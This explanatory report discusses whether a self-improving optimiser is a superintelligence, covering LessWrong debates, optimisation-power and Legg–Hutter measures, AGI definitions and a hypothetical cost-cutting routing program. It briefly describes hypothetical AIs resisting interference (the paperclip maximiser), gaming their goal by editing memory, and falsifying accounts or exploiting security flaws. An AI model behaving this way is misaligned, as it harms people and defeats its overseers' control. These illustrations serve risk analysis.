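# Does a powerful self-improving optimiser count as a superintelligence, and does the answer change the danger?

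## What is being asked, and what do the words mean?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) prefer the term "really powerful optimization process", by which they mean a system that is extremely good at bringing about a particular kind of result, whether or not anyone would say it has a mind. These may not be the same thing. Suppose a program builds a model of its surroundings, uses the model to get better at what it does, and then repeats the process. This report asks whether such a program is a superintelligence and, if it isn't, whether it is any less dangerous.

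This question mostly comes up in arguments about something else. Around 2012, users of the online forum LessWrong were discussing the thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In the thread *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a commenter called cousin_it described a conversation they had had several times. The other person says that a smart AI will surely be able to tell right from wrong, since humans can. cousin_it asks them to forget the word "intelligence" and picture a machine that examines every available action and mechanically takes the one leading to the most paperclips. With enough computing power and knowledge, the machine might find a way to turn the whole world into a paperclip factory, and it would resist anyone who interfered, because its goal doesn't include people. The other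 person objects that such a machine would not be truly intelligent, but concedes when pressed that it could be very dangerous because it is so efficient. cousin_it remarks under their breath that this was their own meaning of "superintelligent" all along.

Jaron Lanier once argued on a panel that no machine could be intelligent, because it was just a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the source of much of the vocabulary here, asked whether that would still hold for a program that repeatedly rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew off to Alpha Centauri. The essay *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, which retells the story, compares such disputes to the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls with nobody near makes a sound. One person uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience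 in somebody's head, but they don't disagree about the tree. The essay recommends that people stop using the disputed word and say what they mean by it.

This works only if the two sides agree about the tree. Someone who calls the paperclip machine "not truly intelligent" may also be predicting that it would fail. In the LessWrong thread, a user called Dmytry argued roughly that a machine told to make paperclips might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and count infinitely many, or alter its own memory so that the goal registers as met. cousin_it answered that changing the machine's memory does not meet a goal stated about the world, just as a program solving one equation will not accept a number that solves a different one. Neither persuaded the other. They disagreed about what a machine would do, so swapping one word for another would not have ended the dispute.

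### The basic terms

An *optimiser* is a process that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high in some ordering, whether or not it has a mind. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would make a car, and shuffling just the parts of the air conditioner nearly always makes the car worse. The designers therefore found one of a very small fraction of possible arrangements, and the smaller that fraction, the more powerful the optimiser. Yudkowsky measures this power in bits. The ordering need not reflect anyone's wishes. Natural selection produces rabbits without foresight, by keeping the mutations that happen to help.

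Yudkowsky suggests that it is useful to see a process as an optimiser when its results are easier to predict than its steps. A person playing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can be fairly sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. With billiard balls, by contrast, one normally has to trace their whole paths to know where they will stop.

An *environment model* is an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of its actions. A system with such a model can test possible actions in advance and discard the bad ones without carrying them out. Natural selection has no model, so everything has to be tried in reality. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a system that takes in sensory information and sends out motor instructions. Between the two are a model linking possible actions to possible outcomes and a utility function, which is a rule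 for scoring the outcomes. Changing that rule changes which outcomes the same machinery steers towards.

*Self-improvement* is a system's use of its own abilities to increase those abilities. A program that engineers upgrade every month gets better, but it does not improve itself. The idea can sound as though it required ambition, and Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) is useful on why it doesn't. He takes up a common proposal for a safe AI, the "oracle", which would only answer questions and so, its proposers say, would need no goals. He replies that an oracle has to decide what to find out, pick good answers out of all the possible ones, and improve its own code until it is capable enough to answer. Improving the code is then one more chore on the way to an answer. (This assumes that the oracle reaches its full ability by its own work. If engineers had brought it there already,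 it could skip that chore.)

A *narrow superhuman system*, such as a Go program, is better than any human at one kind of task and useless outside it. *Playing Taboo* gives the examples of Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the calculating service WolframAlpha, which would both be helpless if dropped in a lake or left to find their own electricity. Animals can be narrow too. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a human who watches both may build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

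Finally, an *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Danger" here means existential risk, so a program that ruins a company doesn't count, though it is dangerous in the everyday sense. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a case that would count, in which an AI trained to make humans smile ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

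### Where "really powerful optimization process" came from

The same 2004 document, a proposal for what a benevolent AI (Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI") should aim at, contains an early use of the phrase. In a "misleading terminology alert" near the top, Yudkowsky says he still calls such a system an artificial intelligence or a superintelligence, although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He again described a Friendly AI as an optimization process in a post to the SL4 mailing list on 12 June 2004. *SIAI CV critique*, a critique of the proposal, abbreviates the phrase to "RPOP" and gives the full version in brackets.

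Four years later, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky described how he had arrived at the idea. He had been thinking about human intelligence and natural selection, which both produce intricate designs, and had treated them as opposites. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story around a physical effect that forced a certain outcome, and therefore everything that had to happen first. The effect had no thoughts and did not evolve. Comparing the three, he says, he saw that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

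He thought this phrase was better even than the usual "achieving goals", because "goal" is a word about minds. Once people picture an agent that wants something, they ask whether it is wise enough to judge between its goals, or whether it will realise that its programmers meant something else. The hopeful person in the paperclip conversation was relying on these questions, but they make little sense when asked about a physical effect that merely narrows the range of possible futures. The new phrase was meant to make the argument about danger apply even to a machine with no human-like mind.

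The LessWrong Wiki's *Really powerful optimization process* gives much the same reason: the term "artificial intelligence" can have anthropomorphic connotations, and an AI that was neither human-like nor sentient could theoretically still have drastic and precise effects on the future. An earlier version of the entry, which Zack M. Davis created, made the stronger claim that such an AI *can* have these effects. It called the AI "simply a very powerful device" and denied that it would be a successor species or a god.

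Yudkowsky preferred "process" to "optimiser" partly because it covers an economy and a history of science as well as natural selection. A reader of *Optimization* had pointed out that how good a car someone can build depends on the society around them. The same person might build a motor vehicle with a workshop and a junkyard, but perhaps only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. "Optimiser" is shorter and more convenient for a single program, but something called an optimiser need not have a single mind inside.

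### The complaint against the phrase

In the 2012 thread, the user Matt_Simpson responded to the paperclip conversation by suggesting that people replace "AI" with "outcome pump". Paul Crowley offered "a really powerful optimization process" instead. Some other users strongly disliked this.

One critic complained that the phrase assumes its conclusion. Its users think "AI" misleads people but leave their reasons unstated, so to an outsider the new name looks like a sneaky way of shifting the burden of proof. It is like renaming the Moon "a giant ball of Gouda". Everyone already accepts that the Moon is giant and a ball, but the name also adds the claim that it is made of cheese, without arguing for it.

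Another complaint was that the phrase describes the wrong thing. This critic wrote that people who talk about optimization processes soon end up talking about something that remakes its environment to reach a predetermined result. The critic thought this had more in common with grey goo (imagined microscopic machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything) than with anything people normally call intelligent. Neither evolution nor humanity is working towards a predetermined result. Programs that design circuits or aircraft wings do have a fixed target, but they work towards it inside a simulation and don't change the outside world. The critic added that an intelligent agent might have the goal of disturbing the world as little as possible, in which case a cleverer version of it would change less.

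Defenders of the phrase replied that you can name a kind of thing without claiming that one exists, and that "artificial intelligence" brings in assumptions of its own. One of them also explained their own switch to the phrase. They were fairly confident that all intelligences are optimisers but unsure of the converse, and on reflection, many of the things they had wanted to say about intelligences were things they believed about optimisers.

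The burden-of-proof complaint seems right that a name can establish very little. Nobody can learn from the words "really powerful optimization process" whether such a system is possible, or whether it would act on the world if someone built it. As a label, though, the phrase does no harm that "superintelligence" doesn't also do. The grey goo complaint is more useful because it shows how much the phrase covers. A wing-design program confined to its simulator and a machine that remakes the planet are both optimisers, but only the second has a model of the real world and acts on it. People who favour the phrase don't always keep the terms apart either. In LessWrong's entry on the *paperclip maximizer*, "an extremely powerful optimizer" is followed by "a highly intelligent agent" in brackets, as though the two meant the same thing, which is the point in dispute.

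### A routing program in four stages

Suppose a delivery firm tells a program to lower the firm's costs. The program's abilities can grow one step at a time while the instruction stays the same.

At stage 1 the program only searches delivery routes. It takes a list of addresses and a table of driving times, and looks for an order of visits with a short total driving time. A van with 20 stops can make them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, so this is a hard optimisation problem. Suppose the program solves it far better than any human dispatcher. It is then a narrow superhuman system, and it represents drivers and streets only as numbers that someone else entered.

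At stage 2 the optimiser also models traffic, staff and customers. It can predict that a bridge will jam at five o'clock, that a driver given three late shifts in a row will call in sick, and that a customer will accept delivery on Thursday for a small discount. It can then find ways to save money that searching over routes alone could not, some of which work by changing what people do.

By stage 3 the model includes the program's own code and hardware. The program predicts that a different search method would find cheaper plans, switches to it, and then uses it to look for the next improvement. It still does all of this to plan deliveries.

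At stage 4, the program can apply the same abilities to almost any task. It can draft a contract, redesign an engine or find a flaw in a bank's security, and it does whichever of these lowers the firm's costs.

Hardly anyone would call the stage 1 program a superintelligence. If the stage 4 program does nearly everything far better than people do, anyone who accepts Bostrom's definition has to call it one. Stage 3, the system described at the outset, is harder to classify. It models its surroundings and uses the model to become a better optimiser, but that description doesn't guarantee that it would ever reach stage 4. Whether it would depends on how such programs work, not on how we define "superintelligence".

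People easily confuse three questions about the stage 3 program. The first is what "superintelligence" means, which depends on how people use the word or how a writer has chosen to define it. The second is whether this program fits the definition. Answering that requires examining how far the program's abilities reach, and two people with the same definition may still disagree. The third is whether the program is dangerous, which depends on what it can do and what it would do to lower costs. The person in the paperclip conversation gave way on the danger but not on the word. Someone else might call the stage 4 program a superintelligence and expect no harm from it, believing that anything so clever would understand what the firm really wanted.

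## How is an optimiser's power measured?

The stage 3 routing program uses its model to become a better optimiser, so we need a way to compare optimisers. Yudkowsky suggested one in *Optimization* and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure compares the optimiser's result with the result expected from picking an outcome at random.

The calculation has four steps. You first rank all the possible outcomes according to what the optimiser prefers. Then you count how many of them are at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide this by the total number of possible outcomes. The answer is the probability that a random pick would do at least as well. These probabilities are often extremely small, so the final step is to take the negative base-2 logarithm, which turns them into bits:

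> optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Each extra bit means that the target is half the size, and a one-in-a-million target is worth about 20 bits. (Bostrom uses "optimization power" for something else, the work that goes into improving a system.)

Suppose the stage 1 routing program has to plan a round of ten stops. The van can make them in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders, and the program prefers orders with a shorter driving time. If no two orders take exactly the same time, the scores look like this:

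| Order the program finds | Orders at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The worst | 3,628,800 | 0 |
| Halfway down the ranking | 1,814,400 | 1 |
| Third best | 3 | 20.2 |
| Second best | 2 | 20.8 |
| The best | 1 | 21.8 |

A program that picked an order at random would score about 1.4 bits on average. Ties lower scores. If the van returned to its depot and every street took equally long in both directions, each order would tie with its reverse, and the best result would score 20.8 bits instead of 21.8.

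### Power and efficiency

A search that tries every order always finds the best one, so it gets the highest possible score, even though it is about the least clever method there is. This hardly matters with ten stops, because a computer can check all 3.6 million orders in moments, but with 20 stops a computer checking a billion orders a second would need about 77 years.

The score also depends heavily on the size of the problem. The best order of 20 stops scores 61.1 bits. A program that only got into the top millionth of those orders would score about 20 bits, even though more than two trillion orders would be better than the one it found. That is nearly as much as the third-best order of ten stops scores. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure seemed to depend mainly on the size of the problem and left out the number of attempts.

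Money causes a similar difficulty. In *Playing Taboo*, Luke Muehlhauser imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. He could then achieve many more of his goals in many more situations, but he doubts that anyone would say his intelligence had gone up. He therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used, as Yudkowsky had already suggested. Yudkowsky also didn't want to call something intelligent just for scoring many bits in a single domain, such as chess, so he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many different kinds of task while using few resources. The stage 1 program hits small targets and may use few resources, but it can only plan routes.

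Dividing by resources gives odd results. Suppose a second routing program finds the third-best order of ten stops after checking 5,000 orders. It scores about 0.004 bits per order checked, nearly 700 times as much as exhaustive search, which seems fair. But a program that picks one order at random and stops scores an average of 1.4 bits for its single check, far more than either of the others.

The economist Robin Hanson objected at the time that the division made little sense. He recommended a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its various inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky admitted that his division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind may be much better designed. He didn't think economics had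 solved the problem either. Economists compare different inputs by their market prices, but there is no market inside a mind. If a mind would give up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind is just bad at using its processor. Yudkowsky was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked.

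*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a similar formal definition. A system's "grasp" is the performance it can reach at each budget of work, with a fixed limit on outside information such as hints. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can match every level of performance the second can reach, using no more work. The random guesser no longer wins, because there are results it can't reliably reach on any budget. Some systems can't be ranked against each other. For example, one chess engine may play better with little computation and another with a lot.

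Someone making this comparison has to decide what belongs to the system. Muehlhauser's ten billion dollars are clearly not part of his brain, but other cases are less obvious. Sunehag gives the example of a language model inside a larger program, which checks each answer and makes the model try again if the answer fails. The checking and retrying count if the system is the whole program, but not if it is the model alone.

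The number of bits does not depend on how much work went into a success. Sunehag cites OpenAI's report of September 2026 that roughly 10,000 AI agents produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) over 88 hours to prove a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A mathematician who found the same proof by hand in an afternoon would score the same number of bits.

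For existential risk, raw power matters more than efficiency. *Optimization* argues that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future couldn't do much harm or good. An AI with a strong ability could do either, and it wouldn't matter to the people affected whether that ability came from clever methods or huge amounts of computing power. Efficiency does affect how soon such a system could exist and who could afford to run it.

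### The Legg–Hutter measure

Yudkowsky's formula scores one result at a time, and he added breadth in words. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put breadth into the formula itself. After surveying existing definitions, they summed up intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's score is:

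> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward is never more than 1.
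- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to get in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment with a 13-bit description counts for an eighth as much as one with a 10-bit description.
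- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which they call universal intelligence.

An environment's rewards implicitly set the agent's goal. For example, rewarding checkmate makes the goal winning at chess, and rewarding short routes makes it planning efficient deliveries.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone taking an intelligence test might have to say what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers and then gives 58. People who answer 10 prefer the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that do the same.

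The formula gives specialists very low scores. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward came next. Nine times out of ten, the learner repeats whatever action has brought the most reward in that situation, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but it fails nearly everywhere else, and chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit some simple pattern in almost any environment. It would also outscore the stage 1 routing program. If the stage 3 program only ever got better at planning deliveries, it could gain many bits of optimisation power while its Legg–Hutter score barely changed.

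AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because the calculation is impossible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the same scale as a loose guide to levels of machine ability.

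The formula doesn't count the computing resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter considered limiting them and rejected the idea as "either superfluous, or wrong". A limit would be superfluous if every real machine has limited resources anyway. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, the limit would be wrong, because it would be odd to deny that the machines running on it were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an impossibly large look-up table with a prepared answer for every situation as intelligent, as long as it performed well. The formula does give higher scores to agents that learn quickly from experience, however much computing the learning takes.

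Many people in the field seem to disagree about how a measure of intelligence should account for the resources a system uses. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports that Wang's definition had the most support of nine in a 2018 survey, with 56% of respondents agreeing. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) divides a system's score by its storage capacity, so a giant look-up table scores lower than a compact program that gives the same answers.

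Legg and Hutter are right that a machine with an enormous score would be impressive however much computing power it used. Their argument works less well for comparing two real machines, which may use very different amounts. If one scores higher, the score alone doesn't show whether it has a better method or just a bigger data centre.

### Natural selection as a test

Natural selection is a good test of these measures because it clearly has no mind. In effect, it ranks outcomes by how many copies genes leave of themselves. Nobody can calculate how many bits of optimisation a butterfly represents, but the number must be huge, as it is for the Corolla. Natural selection also works across different domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver.

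Natural selection is extremely inefficient, however. Yudkowsky estimates that it has taken 3.85 billion years and about 10⁴⁴ experiments, and expects that human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would produce far better designs. Nobody can run that comparison, but engineers have achieved a great deal in a few centuries, even if they can't yet build a butterfly. Natural selection is less efficient partly because it has no environment model. Even where every small change in the right direction helps, it only moves gradually from one variant to the next, whereas an engineer can work out where those changes lead and go straight to that design.

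By Yudkowsky's definition, natural selection is a very powerful optimiser with hardly any intelligence. He explains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that he included resources in the definition partly to stop natural selection from looking as intelligent as humans, so this result can't count as independent support for it.

Sometimes natural selection isn't optimising at all. One variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. The formula needs a consistent ranking, but these variants have none, so a population that cycles through them never reaches a higher rank.

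The Legg–Hutter measure is harder to apply here, because someone would first have to decide what counts as natural selection's actions, observations and rewards. If mutations are the actions and surviving offspring are the reward, natural selection would probably score low, because it needs many generations to learn anything and would miss a lot of reward in the meantime.

### How should the outcomes be counted?

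The same result can be worth very different numbers of bits, depending on how outcomes are counted. The table above counts each order of stops as a separate outcome. Suppose the firm only cares about the total driving time in whole minutes, and the possible totals run from 120 to 375. There are then 256 possible outcomes, and the best is worth 8 bits instead of 21.8, even though the program has done the same thing. Most real-world outcomes vary continuously, so they can't simply be counted, and the choice of how to measure them is even more open.

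A commenter called Toby gave a sharper example under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One program has to output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Another program has to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although writing the song is much harder.

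Yudkowsky replied that the first task only looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. Someone who could only try random strings, and learn whether each one passed, would find it harder than the song. Another commenter pointed out that this changes the problem. If the test gave a score instead of a pass or fail, you could correct the string bit by bit, and the first task would be easy again. Yudkowsky's defence works for the formula, which is only meant to measure how rare good outcomes are. But a rare outcome isn't necessarily difficult to reach, and people usually want to know whether a program can do difficult things.

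Comparing the result with what would have happened anyway can make the count less arbitrary. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimiser does nothing or takes some standard action. Suppose experienced drivers working without the program would choose one of the three best orders on one day in eight. Against that default, the third-best order is worth 3 bits instead of 20.2. This figure is closer to what the firm would want to know before paying for the program, but it depends on how good the firm's drivers are.

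*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also starts from a distribution, but treats optimising power as an adjustable number. For a Boltzmann optimiser, a power of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raising it moves probability towards outcomes with higher value. In an example with four outcomes, only the best one is still gaining probability when the power reaches 10. Another optimiser in the paper goes directly to the best outcome at any power above 0, so a power of 1 is enough for it to succeed completely, while the same power gives the Boltzmann optimiser only a small shift in probability. This measure is useful for studying one optimiser as it gets stronger, but it doesn't provide a common unit like bits.

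Legg and Hutter's measure also has a counting problem, because the length of a program depends on the computer it runs on. Switching to another reference computer changes all complexities by no more than a fixed number of bits, but this can still change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and expect the effect to be small if the reference computer is simple and the agents are highly intelligent. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of reference computer is restricted, and _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) cites a result that the right choice can make any software agent optimal. Legg and Hutter's restriction to simple machines is a sensible reply, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to pick the simplest one.

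The preference for simple environments is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the definition's appeal to Occam's razor. Weighting environments on some other basis could change how agents rank.

### How do we know what the optimiser prefers?

The routing program's preferences are known because the firm supplied them. In other cases an observer has to work them out from behaviour, and almost any behaviour will fit some set of preferences. For example, any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so getting it would be a 30-bit achievement for anyone who had wanted exactly that sequence. Hanson raised this worry under *Optimization*, but added that it doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

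Yudkowsky argues that a claim about a system's preferences is justified only if it helps predict what the system does. Suppose you want to send someone a description of everything a system does. You have a reason to call the system an optimiser if starting with "it wants this, and it is this good at getting it" shortens the rest of the message by more than the length of those words. A random coin fails this test because describing what it "wanted" takes as long as listing the tosses. A coin that always lands heads also fails, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description.

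A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected to this reasoning because the number of bits measures how unlikely a result is without an optimiser, but not how likely it is with one. If any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that there is no optimiser, even though luck would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems correct, so using the number as evidence also requires some idea of how powerful the suspected optimiser would be.

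Recent work on goal-directedness raises the same questions. MacDermott and colleagues consider a system directed towards a goal to the extent that you can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective.

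One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a maze with no cheese in it, where wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest available score, so all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. That doesn't seem much of a problem, because if the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, we can't learn from its movements whether it wants any, and a score of zero for all behaviour is reasonable.

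They have a better argument, which is that the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. The problem is more serious for the routing program. A program that aims to lower the firm's costs and one that aims to lower the cost figure in the firm's accounts will behave identically until there is a chance to falsify the accounts. Changing the situation, for example by putting bread in the maze, can separate some of these possibilities, but nobody can test every situation in advance.

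Rajcic and Søgaard also show that the calculations become unmanageable once several agents respond to each other. With two mice in the maze, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Yudkowsky similarly said in 2008 that whether to describe something as having goals depends partly on the observer, and that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict humans as if they were machinery, without referring to goals.

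An observer who chooses the task doesn't have to guess the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives language models tasks such as building towers from blocks, and separately measures the skills each task needs, such as judging a block's height. It then compares each model's result with what the model could have achieved by using those skills fully. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than chance. A model that is bad at judging heights can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this kind of approach could in theory deal with some of their odder examples, such as a stone that "wants" cheese but can't move. However, the score measures how fully a model uses its skills rather than how powerful it is, and the method can't reveal a goal that nobody thought to test.

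### Can anyone work out the number?

With ten stops, a computer can list every order and find the exact score. With 20 stops, it can still estimate the score by sampling random orders. If none of a million random orders is as good as the program's, the score is probably at least 18 bits, but it could be as high as 61. Even an estimate is difficult at stage 2, because the outcomes now include which drivers call in sick and which customers complain, and nobody has a complete list to sample from.

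Yudkowsky accepts that optimisation power can almost never be calculated exactly for real problems. He compares it to Bayesian updating, the ideal method for revising beliefs in light of evidence, which nobody can carry out perfectly but which still guides the design of practical methods. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular system has passed some level of power.

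Legg and Hutter's measure can't be computed, because no program can find K, the length of the shortest description, for every environment. They reply that a definition doesn't have to work as a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check for every possible pattern. For a practical test, they suggest generating many environments at random, trying the agent in each, and replacing K with a related, computable quantity that also counts running time.

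José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which people have taken, already used such a quantity. One of the easier questions is to continue the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and the questions get harder as the patterns get more complex. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a new version for systems beyond the human level. Legg and Hutter's main complaint about the original was that it only requires predicting a sequence. Success in the real world also requires acting, seeing what happens and adjusting.

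*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much energy intelligence needs, calls the Legg–Hutter measure practically uncomputable and replaces it with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score between 0 and 1. Anyone can calculate the total, but somebody has to choose the tasks and the weights. Legg and Hutter had criticised tests of this kind because a machine made of separate programs, one for each type of question, could do well on the test and be almost useless for anything else. To tell the stage 4 routing program from a large bundle of narrow ones, a tester would have to give it tasks that its makers hadn't prepared it for.

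## Which definitions of superintelligence would it meet?

Bostrom's definition is ambiguous in three ways. A superintelligence has to exceed human performance "greatly", it has to do so in "virtually all" domains, and he doesn't specify which humans it has to beat. The stage 3 routing program models its surroundings and uses the model to become a better optimiser, but that description is too general to resolve any of these ambiguities. Other writers resolve them differently, so the same system can meet some definitions but not others.

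### How many kinds of task?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". If he meant "all" literally, the definition excludes any machine that some person can nearly match at even one intellectual activity.

Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he required a superintelligence to be far cleverer than even the most brilliant people in nearly every field, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics but hopeless with people would not qualify. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, report that he calls systems that are far better than humans in only one area "domain-specific" superintelligences.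 They give as examples Deep Blue and AlphaZero, Google's program for playing Go, chess and shogi. Someone could therefore call the stage 1 program a domain-specific superintelligence at planning routes, but calling it a superintelligence without that qualifier would be a much bigger claim.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction or steering problem, except those where there is little room to improve on humans. Noughts and crosses is one such exception, because a careful child can already play it perfectly. The stage 3 program predicts the jam on the bridge and steers the van another way, but it can predict and steer only for deliveries.

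Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate breadth and performance separately. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means an AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Their scale has five levels of performance:

- Emerging: about as good as an unskilled human.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
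- Expert: at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

"Skilled" means that a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people fluent in English. At each level a system is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is a superhuman narrow AI because it beats the world's top scientists at that one task. A system that is both superhuman and general is an artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

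To count as general, a system must reach the level it is rated at on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't fix the proportion, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since each person's abilities are also uneven and we still call people generally intelligent. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, and they think testers could show that a system isn't general by finding a handful of things that people can typically do and it can't.

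The stage 3 program fits awkwardly into this scheme. It deals with routes, traffic, staff, customers and its own code, which is far more than a Go program does and far less than a person does. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the choice between "narrow" and "general" and instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This suits the routing program better, because most of the change between stages 1 and 4 is in its breadth. But we would still have to decide which level a superintelligence must reach.

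*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another weakness that definitions based on performance share. The person claiming that a system is general usually chooses the tasks, and can lengthen or shorten the list afterwards. Our delivery firm could draw up 50 logistics tasks, show that its program beats every human dispatcher at all of them, and announce a superhuman general intelligence. The results might be accurate, but the word "general" would be misleading because all 50 tasks are about deliveries.

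One remedy is to take the list from somewhere else. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from test results. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory as a particular weakness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also proposes a taxonomy of human cognition, and argues that existing tests neither cover its full breadth nor compare machines with people reliably. Lists like these would quickly show that the delivery firm's claim is unfounded. However, they are designed to test whether a machine matches human abilities, and a superintelligence has to far exceed them.

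### How much better, and better than whom?

Neither Good, who writes "far surpass", nor Bostrom, who writes "greatly exceeds", says by how much. Morris and colleagues require only that the system outperform everyone, by any margin. They add that a superhuman system might also do things people can't do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, a speed superintelligence, does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on his book, quotes his example of a brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a human brain. Running at 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working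 day.

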